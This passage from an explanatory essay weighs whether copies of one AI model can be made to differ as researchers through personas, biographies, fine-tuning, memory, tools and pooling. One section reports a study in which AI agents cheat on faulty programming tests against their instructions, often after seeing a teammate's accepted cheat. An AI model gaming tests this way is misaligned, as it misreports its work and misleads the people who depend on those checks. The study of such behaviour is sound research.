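where c is the error that all copies of the model share on this question, s is the pull of the persona, and u is chance. Suppose that c has a variance of 9 and u a variance of 1. Without personas, the correlation between copies is 9/10, or 0.9, and even a very large team is worth only about 1.1 independent estimates. Now give half the copies one view and half the opposite view, so that s has a variance of 10. The correlation falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and the effective number doubles to about 2.2. But each copy's answer has also become less accurate, with a variance of 20 instead of 10. When the group averages its answers, the two pulls cancel and c remains, so the average is exactly as inaccurate as it was before.

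An outlook can improve the average only by changing c, which means leading copies to make different mistakes about the world. Instructions about methods seem more likely to do this than instructions about beliefs. Lasting differences between countries, such as their histories, may mislead a copy that compares countries with one another. A copy that follows each country over time avoids that problem, but something else that changed in the same years may mislead it. If these two copies agree, their result is more believable than if two copies with opposite politics had agreed using the same method.

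Copies with assigned outlooks may still try a narrower range of analyses than people do. Miao and colleagues compared human teams' results with the pooled results of thousands of analyses by copies with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas. If the human results had followed the same distribution as the copies' results, 5% of them would have fallen in the range of the copies' most extreme 5%, but 13.5% did. Miao and colleagues suspect that the human teams reported their results selectively. People may instead have tried a wider range of analyses, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical method that the copies never used.

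A direct test would use invented data with a known right answer. One group of copies would work as economists, another as sociologists and a third as epidemiologists, with no hint about what to find, while a fourth group would have no persona. If the average estimate across the three disciplines was closer to the truth than the average from the same number of copies without personas, imitating disciplinary training would have made some of the copies' errors independent. If it was just as far off, the personas would have changed the copies' methods without correcting their shared mistakes.

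## How does a scientist's life history affect what gets studied?

In large records of who invented or published what, people's backgrounds are related to the subjects they choose, but the effects are modest and most have more than one possible explanation. These records are better evidence than many-analyst studies, which can't show whether researchers' lives affect which problems they choose because the organisers set the question for everybody.

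### Inventing for women

Linda Griffith, a professor at MIT, studies endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows outside it. The condition has affected her life. Rembrand Koning of Harvard Business School tells her story in The Conversation to introduce a large study of who invents what.

*Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021) examined 441,504 American medical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. The researchers used a program designed for indexing medical papers to identify the patents that focused on women's or men's health. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams. Koning and colleagues estimate that if women had invented as much as men, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions for women, an increase of 12%.

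The 35% is a relative difference on a small base. In an earlier version of the study, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), the share of all patents that focused on women rose from about 9.5% to 13.5% over the period. Adding 35% to those shares gives three to five extra patents in every hundred, so most of what women invented had no special connection with women's health.

The difference appeared even within narrow areas such as atrial flutter, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, so even if women are more likely to work in fields such as gynaecology, that can't explain all of it. According to IESE Business School's *Patently underrepresented* (2021), men were less likely than women to focus on either men's or women's health. Women may have done more of the research that is close to patients, where a patient's sex matters more, and this could explain part of the difference.

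An inventor's background seems to matter most when she can decide what to work on. In *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), Koning and colleagues found that when the share of women among the inventors in a research area rose by 10 percentage points, the share of patents focusing on women rose by 1.2 points. The increase came only from teams that women led. Areas with more women in supporting roles did not produce more inventions for women. If the same holds for AI, a company would gain little from giving one copy of a model an unusual history if another copy chose all of that copy's tasks.

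### Learning from classmates

People can also start asking new questions because of whom they meet. Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women. Truffa and Wong (2025), in *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, estimate that this led to 44% more publications on gender-related subjects. The universities also gained more women researchers, but much of the increase in publications came from men already on the staff, who had the same bodies and childhoods as before but different people around them.

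*Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2023) found that innovators in business also tend to make things for people like themselves. Across 3,380 phone apps from American start-ups, women accounted for an average of 54% of each app's use. Their share was about 9 percentage points higher when all the founders were women than when all were men. Entrepreneurs from the richest fifth of families worked in industries where the share of sales going to rich households was about 4% higher than in the industries chosen by those from the poorest fifth, though this American comparison included only 275 people.

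To test whether experience affects founders' choice of industry apart from expected profit, Einiö and colleagues used records of 51,186 Finnish students who later became entrepreneurs. They compared students who had taken the same course at the same school in different years, when the mix of classmates varied more or less by chance. Men whose year group had 34 percentage points more women later entered industries where the share of sales to women was, on average, 0.64 points higher. They did not earn more as a result. The number of female classmates made no clear difference to women's choices.

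Family income followed the same pattern. Entrepreneurs from richer homes were more likely to sell necessities if they had studied with poorer classmates, but classmates' incomes made no difference to what entrepreneurs from poorer homes sold. Einiö and colleagues think this is because everybody already knows a good deal about the groups that dominate business. Collins gave much the same reason why blind people pass as sighted more successfully than sighted people pass as blind.

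Classmates have small effects. In *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (2025), Einiö and colleagues estimate that differences in college classmates explain about a quarter of inventors' tendency to make products for customers of their own sex. The rest could come from childhood, from living in a particular body, or from investors who steer women towards women's products. Businesses are also an imperfect guide to science, because customers pay founders for guessing correctly what they want.

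### Farmers' children and new words

The broadest evidence on scientists comes from *Climbing the Ivory Tower* (Abramitzky, Greska and colleagues, 2024), which matched 46,139 people on the staff lists of American universities between 1900 and 1969 with the census records of their childhood homes. About half of them came from the top fifth of families by the father's estimated income, and fewer than 5% from the bottom fifth.

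A father's job was related to his child's discipline. Abramitzky and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

overrepresentation = share of a discipline's professors whose fathers had a certain job ÷ share of all academics whose fathers had that job

Farmers' children made up 56% of the professors of agriculture but only 23% of all academics, which gives a ratio of about 2.4. A ratio of 1 would mean no connection between a parent's job and the child's discipline. Abramitzky and colleagues then used an embedding program to find the discipline closest in meaning to each job. The average ratio was 3.28 for these closest pairs and 1.03 for all the others.

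George Beadle, one of the farmers' sons, enrolled at Nebraska's agricultural college intending to return to the farm. He became a biologist instead and won a Nobel Prize for discovering how genes control chemical reactions in cells. Growing up on a farm may give a child an interest in plants, useful knowledge or simply a place at an agricultural college, and the ratio does not distinguish between these effects.

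By one rough measure, scientists from poorer homes were also somewhat more likely to introduce new ideas. Abramitzky and colleagues counted papers whose titles contained a word that no earlier title in a large database had used. Raymond Zirkle, a pioneer of radiation biology who grew up on a farm in Oklahoma, introduced one such word, "microbeam". Scientists whose fathers were poorer than three-quarters of all fathers published about 17% more of these papers than scientists whose fathers were richer than three-quarters. Such papers were rare, so the difference comes to one extra paper for every twenty scientists over about a decade.

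The difference may not come from growing up poor. Poor children faced more obstacles to becoming professors, so those who succeeded may have been unusually able or stubborn, and stubborn people may be more willing to try something new. Some may also have coined words for things that better-connected scientists had already named. Background is also a poor predictor of what an individual scientist will do. The father's income, together with age, sex, discipline and the other characteristics in the analysis, accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how many such papers a scientist wrote.

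Scientists from poorer homes published about as much on average as other scientists, but they were more likely to publish nothing. There was also weaker evidence that they were more likely to be among the most prolific 1%. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that this group chose riskier projects. If so, judging scientists by their typical results would miss part of what those from poorer homes contributed.

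### Ramanujan and the people nobody remembers

Averages like these are a poor guide to the effects of a very unusual life. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, born in southern India in 1887, is probably the most famous example. As a teenager he got hold of a book by G. S. Carr, a tutor, that listed about 5,000 mathematical results with very few proofs. Ramanujan worked through it alone and began filling notebooks with his own results. He neglected his other subjects and lost his college scholarship. In 1913, while working as a clerk in Madras, he sent some of his formulas to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge. Hardy recognised a few, but others were unlike anything he had seen.

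Ramanujan may have been original because nobody had taught him the usual way to do mathematics. But because he studied alone, he also spent years rediscovering results that European mathematicians had already proved, and some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong because he did not know the relevant theory. Hardy changed his mind about whether the isolation had been good for Ramanujan's work. In an obituary, he suggested that a better education might have made Ramanujan less original, and that this loss might have outweighed the gain. In lectures published in 1940, he dismissed that idea as "ridiculous sentimentalism".

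We know about Ramanujan, Griffith and the blind biologist Vermeij only because of what they achieved. Mathematicians also receive letters from self-taught people whose proofs are worthless, and nobody writes biographies of them. Abramitzky and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their staff lists include academics who never published, but the lists still leave out talented children who never reached a university.

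A company that gave copies of a model unusual histories could avoid the problem by keeping a record of every copy, counting the failures and comparing the results with those of copies without such histories.

### From a social position to a standpoint

Feminist philosophers have developed the best-known argument that people's positions in society affect what they can know. In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway argued that every observer sees from a particular position, with a particular body, instruments and interests. She did not conclude that all views are equally good, and she warned against romanticising the views of people with little power, because seeing well from their position also takes skill.

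Sandra Harding argued that researchers should start from the lives of people whom powerful institutions have ignored. She also argued that they should examine their own assumptions as critically as their data, which she called "strong objectivity". In her view, a field whose members all share an assumption will have trouble noticing it, however carefully they follow the accepted methods.

Alison Wylie, a philosopher who studies archaeology, gave a more cautious version in *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003). She argues that a social position helps with some questions and not others. A domestic servant may understand a household better than her employers do, because she has to anticipate what they want while they can safely ignore her, but this gives her no advantage in chemistry. A standpoint is a critical understanding of how one's own social position shapes what one can know. Being a servant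 doesn't automatically provide it, but she might reach it by comparing her experiences with those of other servants and asking why their employers never notice certain things.

Archaeology, Wylie's own field, has an example of how position can affect research. The archaeologist Joan Gero looked at studies of early people in North America and found that men mostly worked on spear points and the sites of big-game hunts. Women more often studied simple stone flakes, whose worn edges suggested that people had also used plants. Researchers who focused on hunting paid little attention to this work. The division of work within archaeology, rather than a different view of the past, may have led the women to the flakes. Either way, they had evidence that many of their male colleagues lacked, and it raised a question about the accepted picture.

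Critics often object that standpoint theory assumes all women, or all poor people, think alike. Wylie agrees that a social position does not determine what a person thinks, and the patents support this, since most of the women's inventions did not focus on women's health. But her reply makes the theory hard to test. If only the people who reach the right insight count as having a standpoint, then nobody's failure to reach it can count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers have to say in advance which questions a position should help with and include everyone who holds that position. Koning and colleagues come close to doing this for the choice of what to invent, but not for the quality of the inventions.

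### Finding a question and answering it

Critics also object that once somebody has written a question down, anyone can work on it. Patricia Bath, the first Black woman to receive an American medical patent, noticed that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be blind, and this inspired her laser treatment for cataracts. Her life may help explain why she noticed, but an eye specialist with a different background could check her figures and test the laser, and the result would not depend on who did it.

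This objection is mostly right about answering questions, but it doesn't address finding them. Once one person asks a question that all the copies would have missed, the company can add it to every copy's context the same day. So the copies can benefit from human variety without each having a different life, but they still need someone to have had the relevant experience and said what it made them wonder.

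In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on which unanswered questions about a disease matter most. Researchers can then work on those questions without having the disease themselves. It would be easy to give copies of an AI model a similar list.

But writing a question down does not ensure that anyone will take it seriously. Abramitzky and colleagues found that papers by scientists from poorer homes were cited slightly less. Scientists from richer homes were about 50% more likely to be nominated for a Nobel Prize, and a gap remained after adjusting for publications and citations. Copies of one model might neglect unfamiliar questions even more consistently than people do, because they share a sense of what matters.

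Researchers also find new questions while answering the first one. Someone testing a heart drug must decide which side effects to record, whom to include and whether to compare men with women. According to Koning, women were more likely to test whether their inventions affected the two sexes differently. Some of these smaller questions occur to people only when they see a strange result, so no list made at the start could include them all. Someone with relevant experience may therefore be useful throughout a project.

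### Can a written biography replace a lived past?

If a person's past affects research only through the traces it leaves, giving a copy a detailed record of those traces might have much of the same effect. A company could put a farmer's or a patient's life story into a copy's context and ask the copy to propose research questions. In the immigration experiments, assigning beliefs to copies sometimes changed how they analysed data, but this may not carry over to proposing questions, which is a different task.

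In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with the professional histories of 95 AI researchers. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a profile of one researcher at a time and asked for a research idea that would suit that person. A short profile contained a biography from the researcher's website and the titles of their papers. A detailed profile also drew on the papers' abstracts and described how the researcher's work had developed, which tools and datasets they had built, and which problems they had left open.

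Xu and colleagues then used embeddings to score how similar each idea was to the most similar idea that the model had proposed for anyone else. A higher score means that the two ideas are more alike.

| Profile and method | Average similarity to the closest other idea |
|---|---|
| Short profile, one idea | 0.704 |
| Detailed profile, one idea | 0.706 |
| Detailed profile, best-fitting of five ideas | 0.663 |
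| Detailed profile, five ideas, near-duplicates penalised | 0.608 |

The longer profile made the ideas suit the researchers slightly better, according to an AI judge, but it did not make near-duplicates less common. The ideas became more varied when the model proposed five for each person and a program chose among them using this score:

score = fit with the researcher − 0.2 × similarity to the closest idea already chosen

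The average fit hardly changed, falling from 0.774 to 0.773. The model could evidently produce more varied ideas that suited these people about as well, but picking them out required comparing ideas across the whole group. In blind comparisons, 16 experienced AI researchers also preferred the resulting sets more often than those from short profiles, for both variety and quality.

The similarity rose from 0.663 to 0.689 when Xu and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to propose the ideas and chose the best-fitting one for each person. Both models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so this is only weak evidence that repetition gets worse as models improve.

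The profiles may also have failed to add variety because the researchers were similar. All 95 worked on AI, in five subfields, and two specialists in medical images may well be planning similar projects. Testing this would require comparing the model's ideas with what these people went on to study, using papers too recent to be in its training data. The profiles also consisted of papers and website biographies, which describe careers and seldom mention a sick parent or a childhood on a farm.

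Longer, more personal accounts seem to carry information that short descriptions lack. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories as well as their opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person would. The model predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced them two weeks later. With only basic facts such as age, sex, race and political views, the figure was about 71%. However, the survey supplied the questions, so these results don't show that the model would come up with the same questions as the person it was imitating.

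The details have to come from a real person. If a model invents the biography, it will draw on the same weights that produce its usual ideas. Ang Li and colleagues found signs of this problem in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025). They had models invent descriptions of American voters, then used those descriptions to simulate elections. The more of each description the model made up, the further the simulated results shifted from the real ones towards the Democrats.

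Even a real life story can change when a model summarises it. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) gives an example from interviews about painful experiences such as racial violence. A model summarised one passage as showing the speaker's "hatred for white people", which misrepresented what the person had said. If a company used summaries to fit many lives into its copies' contexts, such errors could replace what was distinctive about a person with a stereotype that all the copies share. Giving each copy the full transcript would be safer, but the copies would cost more to run.

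A full transcript would still contain only what the person thought to mention. A patient might describe her pain at length but leave out a small change in her diet that eased it, because the change seemed unimportant. She could mention it years later if a new finding made it relevant, but a copy of the model could not recover it from the transcript.

For well-known subjects, the missing facts may matter less. A language model has learned from a lot of writing about endometriosis, including patients' accounts, so all its copies have some information about living with it. But they may be unlikely to mention the disease when somebody asks for a promising topic in medicine. Giving one copy a real patient's story could make it much more likely to do so, and this seems to me the most plausible benefit of written biographies. It would be far easier than giving the copy years of experience.

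However, a biography in a prompt can't remove what a model has already learned. Ramanujan's education was unusual mainly because of what it left out. A copy told to think like a clerk in Madras who owns one old textbook would still have weights shaped by the proofs Ramanujan had never seen, and by everything people have since written about him. To make a model that lacked this knowledge, a company would have to train it on different data from the start.

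## Can copies be made to differ through separate data, tools and experience?

Training models on different data from the start is the most thorough way to make AI researchers differ, and the most expensive. Singer and Garzino Demo place it at the deepest of three levels at which AI agents can vary. At the shallowest level, "stochasticity", identical agents differ only because each picks its words partly at random. At the middle level, "perspective", each agent has its own instructions, so one might reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. At the deepest level, "constitution", the agents have different training data or different architectures (the models' mathematical designs). A model that learned mainly from legal texts connects concepts differently from one that learned from biology, so Singer and Garzino Demo expect the two models' errors to be much less correlated.

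Random sampling and assigned perspectives have so far done little to make copies differ in useful ways. Raising the temperature barely improved the estimates made by the teams in Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, and assigned political views mostly pushed copies towards opposite errors. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) helps explain why. In its experiments, models gave probabilities after reasoning about a case. Answers were more alike when they followed the same stretch of reasoning than when they followed different ones, so a copy's own reasoning does give it somewhat distinct beliefs. But one copy's answers usually still helped predict those of another that had reasoned separately. Evans and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning often contains something like a debate between several viewpoints, which makes the model more accurate, but those viewpoints all come from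 the same weights.

The three levels barely account for long experience. A copy that has spent a year on one problem has the same training and architecture as a fresh copy, and perhaps the same instructions, but it also has a year of results, failures and notes. Whether this makes it a different researcher depends partly on where the system stores that experience.

### Weights, notes and instruments

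| Source of difference | What changes | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training from the start | All the weights | As long as the model is in use | A full training run for each model |
| Fine-tuning | Some weights, or a small addition to them | Until later training overrides it | Suitable data and some computing |
| Stored notes | The context only | As long as the copy keeps and rereads them | Processing the notes again at each use |
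| Separate tools | The observations a copy receives | As long as it has access to the tool | Buying and running the equipment |

Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a new model, partly because engineers can leave the original weights alone and train a small addition. A common method, LoRA, treats a block of weights as a table W with d rows and d columns, and adds the product of two thin tables to it:

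new weights = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is small. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. A company could therefore store one W and a thousand different pairs of B and A.

*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) uses this method to give simulated people separate pasts. Each agent has its own addition, trained on events in the life of one survey respondent. When new events arrive, training also includes a random sample of that agent's earlier events so that the agent doesn't lose them.

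Such losses are the main difficulty in continual learning, which means teaching a model many things in sequence without damaging what it learned before. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still lists "catastrophic forgetting" among the major challenges. The forgetting may be less complete than the name suggests. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a model that learned facts one after another. When it could no longer answer questions about an earlier fact, it often gave the newest one instead. Yet if it had learned the earlier fact from repeated statements, a sentence expressing that fact kept about 69% of the probability increase from the original training. Training on varied examples of each fact left only three facts that the model could no longer use.

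Other methods do better over the periods tested so far. *RPMem* (2026) stores an agent's memories in a fixed number of parameters and updates them after each session. Its accuracy on questions about an event was 86.7% straight after the event and 86.5% after further sessions. Events that introduced a new subject also left a much longer-lasting trace than later additions to the same subject. If the same is true of research, copies that start in a field by working on different problems might stay different for some time, much as early teachers had a lasting influence on Soviet and American mathematics.

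Most agents with a lasting memory rely on written notes instead. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 goes through simulated days of about 100,000 words each, roughly what an American reads or hears in a day. Each night the model reads the day's transcript and adds, updates or merges notes, scoring each for importance from 1 to 5. It reads all the notes the next morning, and its weights never change.

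*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that an agent that relies on stored notes is only "the same model with a larger database". On this view, experts reorganise what they know as well as collecting examples, which requires physical changes in a person's brain and would require changes to a model's weights. The paper accepts that good notes can greatly improve an agent's work, but the improvement disappears when the relevant note is missing from the context. If so, whenever a copy failed to look up something from its own experience, it would fall back on the habits it shares with all the other copies.

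The copies may also all omit the same kind of oddity from their notes, because they share a sense of what matters. Notes go out of date as well. *DynamicMem* (2026) compared several memory systems and found that those that retained stable facts well often failed to update facts that had changed.

Separate tools have an advantage over separate datasets because an instrument keeps producing new differences between copies. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, dates the first direct control of laboratory equipment by an AI system to 1990 work by Jan Żytkow and colleagues. Earlier programs mostly analysed data that people had already collected. A program that controls an instrument can choose its next observation. King's robot Adam, for example, chose yeast experiments that would help it decide between competing hypotheses. Two copies with different robot bodies or autonomous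 laboratories would start with different observations and choose different experiments because of them, which would increase the differences between the copies.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading researchers on learning by trial and error, expect experience of this kind to become the main source of AI's knowledge. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits. Future agents would have continuous streams of experience lasting months or years, instead of brief conversations. They would learn more from measured consequences, such as a person's resting heart rate or the strength of a material, than from people's opinions of their answers. Silver and Sutton were writing about how to make agents more capable, not more varied. But if each agent updated its weights from its own stream, agents that began as copies would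 become different without anybody planning it.

### Twelve weeks with separate memories

Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, report a trial in which six agents kept separate memories for about twelve weeks, with no task except to keep going. Each agent also had files in which it described who it was and how it should act, which it reread every time it woke and could rewrite. The agents took up different activities. One, sami, wrote essays and sold a small book of them to a stranger for $5. Another, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music.

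To measure how distinct the agents had become, Masumori and colleagues turned their writing into embeddings and calculated a silhouette score. For each text,

score = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

where a is the average distance to the same agent's other texts and b is the average distance to the texts of the most similar other agent. A score near 1 means that the agents are easy to tell apart, and a score near 0 means that their texts are mixed together. For work that the agents did on their own initiative, the score rose from near zero in early April to a peak in mid-May, then stayed well above its starting level. In the chat room that they shared, it stayed near zero throughout.

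The six agents ran on four different models, so the trial did not test copies alone. Only two pairs shared a model, with sami and uro using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other pair using Gemini 3.1 Pro. An essayist and a composer running on the same weights are a striking example, but the score covers all six agents together. During the trial, Masumori and colleagues also removed instructions that described the agents as assistants with no goals of their own. This change could have made the agents more distinct independently of their memories.

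The trial gives a rough idea of what separate experience costs. After the agents spent their initial budgets, Masumori and colleagues gave them an allowance of $15 a day. If one agent costs that much, a thousand would cost about $5.5 million a year, which is a lot for a university but little for a large AI company.

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, tested the effect of memory more directly. They put fifty agents, all running the same Qwen model, in a simulated social world. Each agent had a description of its personality and a memory that it wrote itself. They then gave twenty agents the memory of another agent with a strongly authoritarian personality, but left their descriptions unchanged. On a set of personality measures, the new memory moved them about 60% of the way towards the authoritarian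 agent. Swapping the descriptions had a slightly smaller effect.

So giving a copy a written memory can change it at least as much as telling it who it is. However, the authoritarian agent's memory consisted of notes in its own voice, which may have worked much like another description of its personality. All twenty tests also used the memory of that same extreme agent, and a memory of two years' work on sapphire crystals might change a copy's outlook much less.

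Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times, and their results suggest that chance alone does little to make groups of copies diverge. Of 37 measures of how the groups developed, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Particular friendships also recurred. Pairs that formed a lasting tie in at least four of the runs were 1.9 times as common as expected by chance, after adjusting for how sociable each agent was. This pattern of friendships appeared with only one combination of model and personalities, so it may not be typical. Still, a company that wants two research groups to diverge should probably give them different members, problems or instruments, rather than just start the same group twice.

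Smaller studies give mixed evidence on whether experience makes copies differ. *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which agents that started out identical developed different behaviour and personalities by talking in a group. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) simulated about a year in the lives of the same few characters three times. One character's notes focused on guilt about his family in one run, on writing as a form of avoidance in another, and on a promised visit in the third. But the study did not establish that these different memories made his later behaviour more varied. The agents did not do scientific research in any of these trials.

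### Does variety improve the research?

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, examined about 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 machine-learning competitions. They looked at the first few ideas in each attempt and noted which type of model the agent planned to build. They measured variety by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of ideas that use a given type, and the sum runs over all the types. If every idea uses the same type, H is 0, and if the ideas are spread evenly over eight types, H is 3. Agents with higher entropy won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This could be because better models know more techniques, so Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment. They told agents built on the model DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas, and compared them with agents encouraged as usual to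 vary their ideas. On 22 competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one way of organising the agent's search, and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of this drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying the same language model, T5, and could not get it to work in time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had also tried something else. In these cases variety protected agents against their own bad programming, and stronger agents would need that protection less. The low-variety instructions also removed a prompt that asked for simple ideas first and advanced ones later, and its removal may have caused part of the drop.

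Other results are mixed. In *FML-bench* (2025), agents that explored more widely tended to do better than other agents using the same language model. The later *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 research tasks, found no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. It also found that always building on the best solution so far worked well when improvements were easy to find, and that broader searches worked better when improvements were rare. Variety should therefore matter most on hard problems, where most attempts bring no improvement. However, these studies varied the ideas within an agent's search and did not give the agents separate past experience.

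The clearest experiment on separate training data is Hodel and West's *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which studied models that learn from text written by models. Each generation loses some of what the previous one knew, especially rare things, and cannot recover it from its own output. Hodel and West divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its part. The copies then wrote new text. Hodel and West mixed this text together, divided it equally among the copies and fine-tuned each one on its new part. They repeated this for ten rounds and tested how well the models could predict real Wikipedia text.

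A single model did best at the start, because it had learned from all the data while the models in groups had each seen only a fraction, but it deteriorated quickly. A group of four models had the best average performance over the full ten rounds. A group of sixteen started badly and improved over time. Hodel and West attribute the later benefit of specialising to the models correcting one another's errors. Most of this benefit remained when they replaced a tenth of the artificial text with real text in every round.

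These models had 125 to 350 million weights, far fewer than current ones, and predicting encyclopedia text is a different task from making discoveries. Copies that run experiments would also receive more new information than these models did. But the copies in this experiment gained from having separate weights even though they learned from one another's output in every round, so partial separation can be useful.

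### How copies become alike again

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has often described the ability of digital copies to share what they learn as one of their great advantages over people. In 2023 he compared it to having 10,000 people who would all know something as soon as one of them had learned it. Each copy studies different data and works out how its weights should change. The system then averages the changes and applies the result to every copy:

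new weights = W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) ÷ N

where Δ₁ is the change that the first copy worked out, and so on. This works because identical copies use every weight in the same way. No two brains have the same connections, so people have to teach one another through language, which carries far less information.

Hinton is right that this is a great strength, but after the update all the copies are identical again. Plain averaging also favours lessons that many copies have learned. If only one copy in a hundred made a particular change, that change is added to the shared weights at a hundredth of its strength and may have little effect unless engineers give it extra weight.

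Sharing notes is a milder form of pooling, and designers have good reasons to encourage it. *Memory as Asset* (2026) describes agents' separate memories as "silos" that prevent them from learning from one another. But Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found that discussion can leave a group with surprisingly few ideas. They had groups of agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal, then estimated the number of effectively different proposals across many discussions. The number per agent fell from 1.03 in groups of three to 0.47 in groups of seven, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Agents' initial ideas were more varied when they wrote separately before talking, and splitting a group into smaller ones made disagreement last longer.

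Contact can spread bad methods too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. Agents could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4% when they saw only honest work. The agents that cheated after seeing a teammate do so wrote their own code rather than copying the teammate's.

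Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings also spread. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, compared with 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after a second warning.

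All the agents in these networks were copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which helps explain why one bad example could reach so many of them. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Like a field planted with a single crop, a population of copies may be immune to a bad example or almost wholly susceptible to it.

Vaid also found that agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. Notes evidently passed on much less of the habit than the full conversation did. They may also pass on less of a good habit, which would make them safer for sharing results but worse for teaching a skill.

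Copies trained on the same reward will tend to learn the same ways of getting it, even if they never communicate. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that repeatedly revised product ideas to make them bolder ended up with a much less varied set. Its ideas scored 0.575 for diversity, compared with 0.739 when people chose the problems and an agent found the solutions. One explanation is that the agent applied the same standard of boldness in every revision, which made the ideas more alike.

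The reward need not have this effect. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to propose more original research and found that its proposals also covered a wider range of research approaches. On a scale where 1 means even coverage of seven categories, the score rose from 0.738 to 0.943. Singer and Garzino Demo would go further by giving groups of agents different and partly conflicting aims, so that the agents would have to search in different places to do well.

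A shared judge or adviser causes a similar problem. In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 researchers, each with a set of 20 yes-or-no choices about beliefs, tools and methods. The value of each choice depended on several of the others, so a method that worked for one researcher might not suit another. In one version, researchers could ask an AI adviser, which gave them part of the solution used by one of the ten most successful researchers. The community improved quickly at first, but its members became alike and settled on a mediocre solution. An adviser that tailored its suggestions to each researcher worked better if researchers used it rarely. When they used it often, the community did best if half the researchers had no adviser.

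This simulation has simple rules, and we can't use it to work out how often real researchers should consult an AI. But its result is consistent with an earlier one by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, whose model O'Brien and colleagues extended. In that model, communities that more often copied successful neighbours did better in the short run but worse in the long run.

### A hundred copies before and after pooling

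A small calculation shows what separate experience adds and what pooling removes. Suppose 100 copies estimate the same quantity. The error that they all share has a variance of 4, and the part that is peculiar to each copy has a variance of 1. The correlation between two copies is

ρ = 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8

and by the formula for the effective number, the group counts as about 1.2 independent copies. Now let each copy spend a year with its own data and instruments, and suppose that this adds 15 to the individual variance, making it 16. The correlation falls to 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, and the effective number rises to about 4.8.

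If the copies then pool everything, each has the average of all 100 experiences. Averaging reduces the variance from 15 to 0.15. Every copy shares the same average, so the copies now differ only by the original chance variance of 1.

| | Shared variance | Individual variance | ρ | Effective number | Variance of one copy's error | Variance of the group average's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
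| Fresh copies | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 5 | 4.01 |
| After a year apart | 4 | 16 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 20 | 4.16 |
| After full pooling | 4.15 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 5.15 | 4.16 |

Pooling returns the effective number to its original value. But as with assigned opinions, the higher effective number did not make the group's average more accurate, because the shared error remained. If the year apart instead reduced the shared variance to 1 and raised the individual variance to 4, ρ would again be 0.2 and the effective number 4.8, but the variance of the average would fall from 4.01 to 1.04. Separate instruments could reduce the shared variance by giving the copies evidence that their common training lacked.

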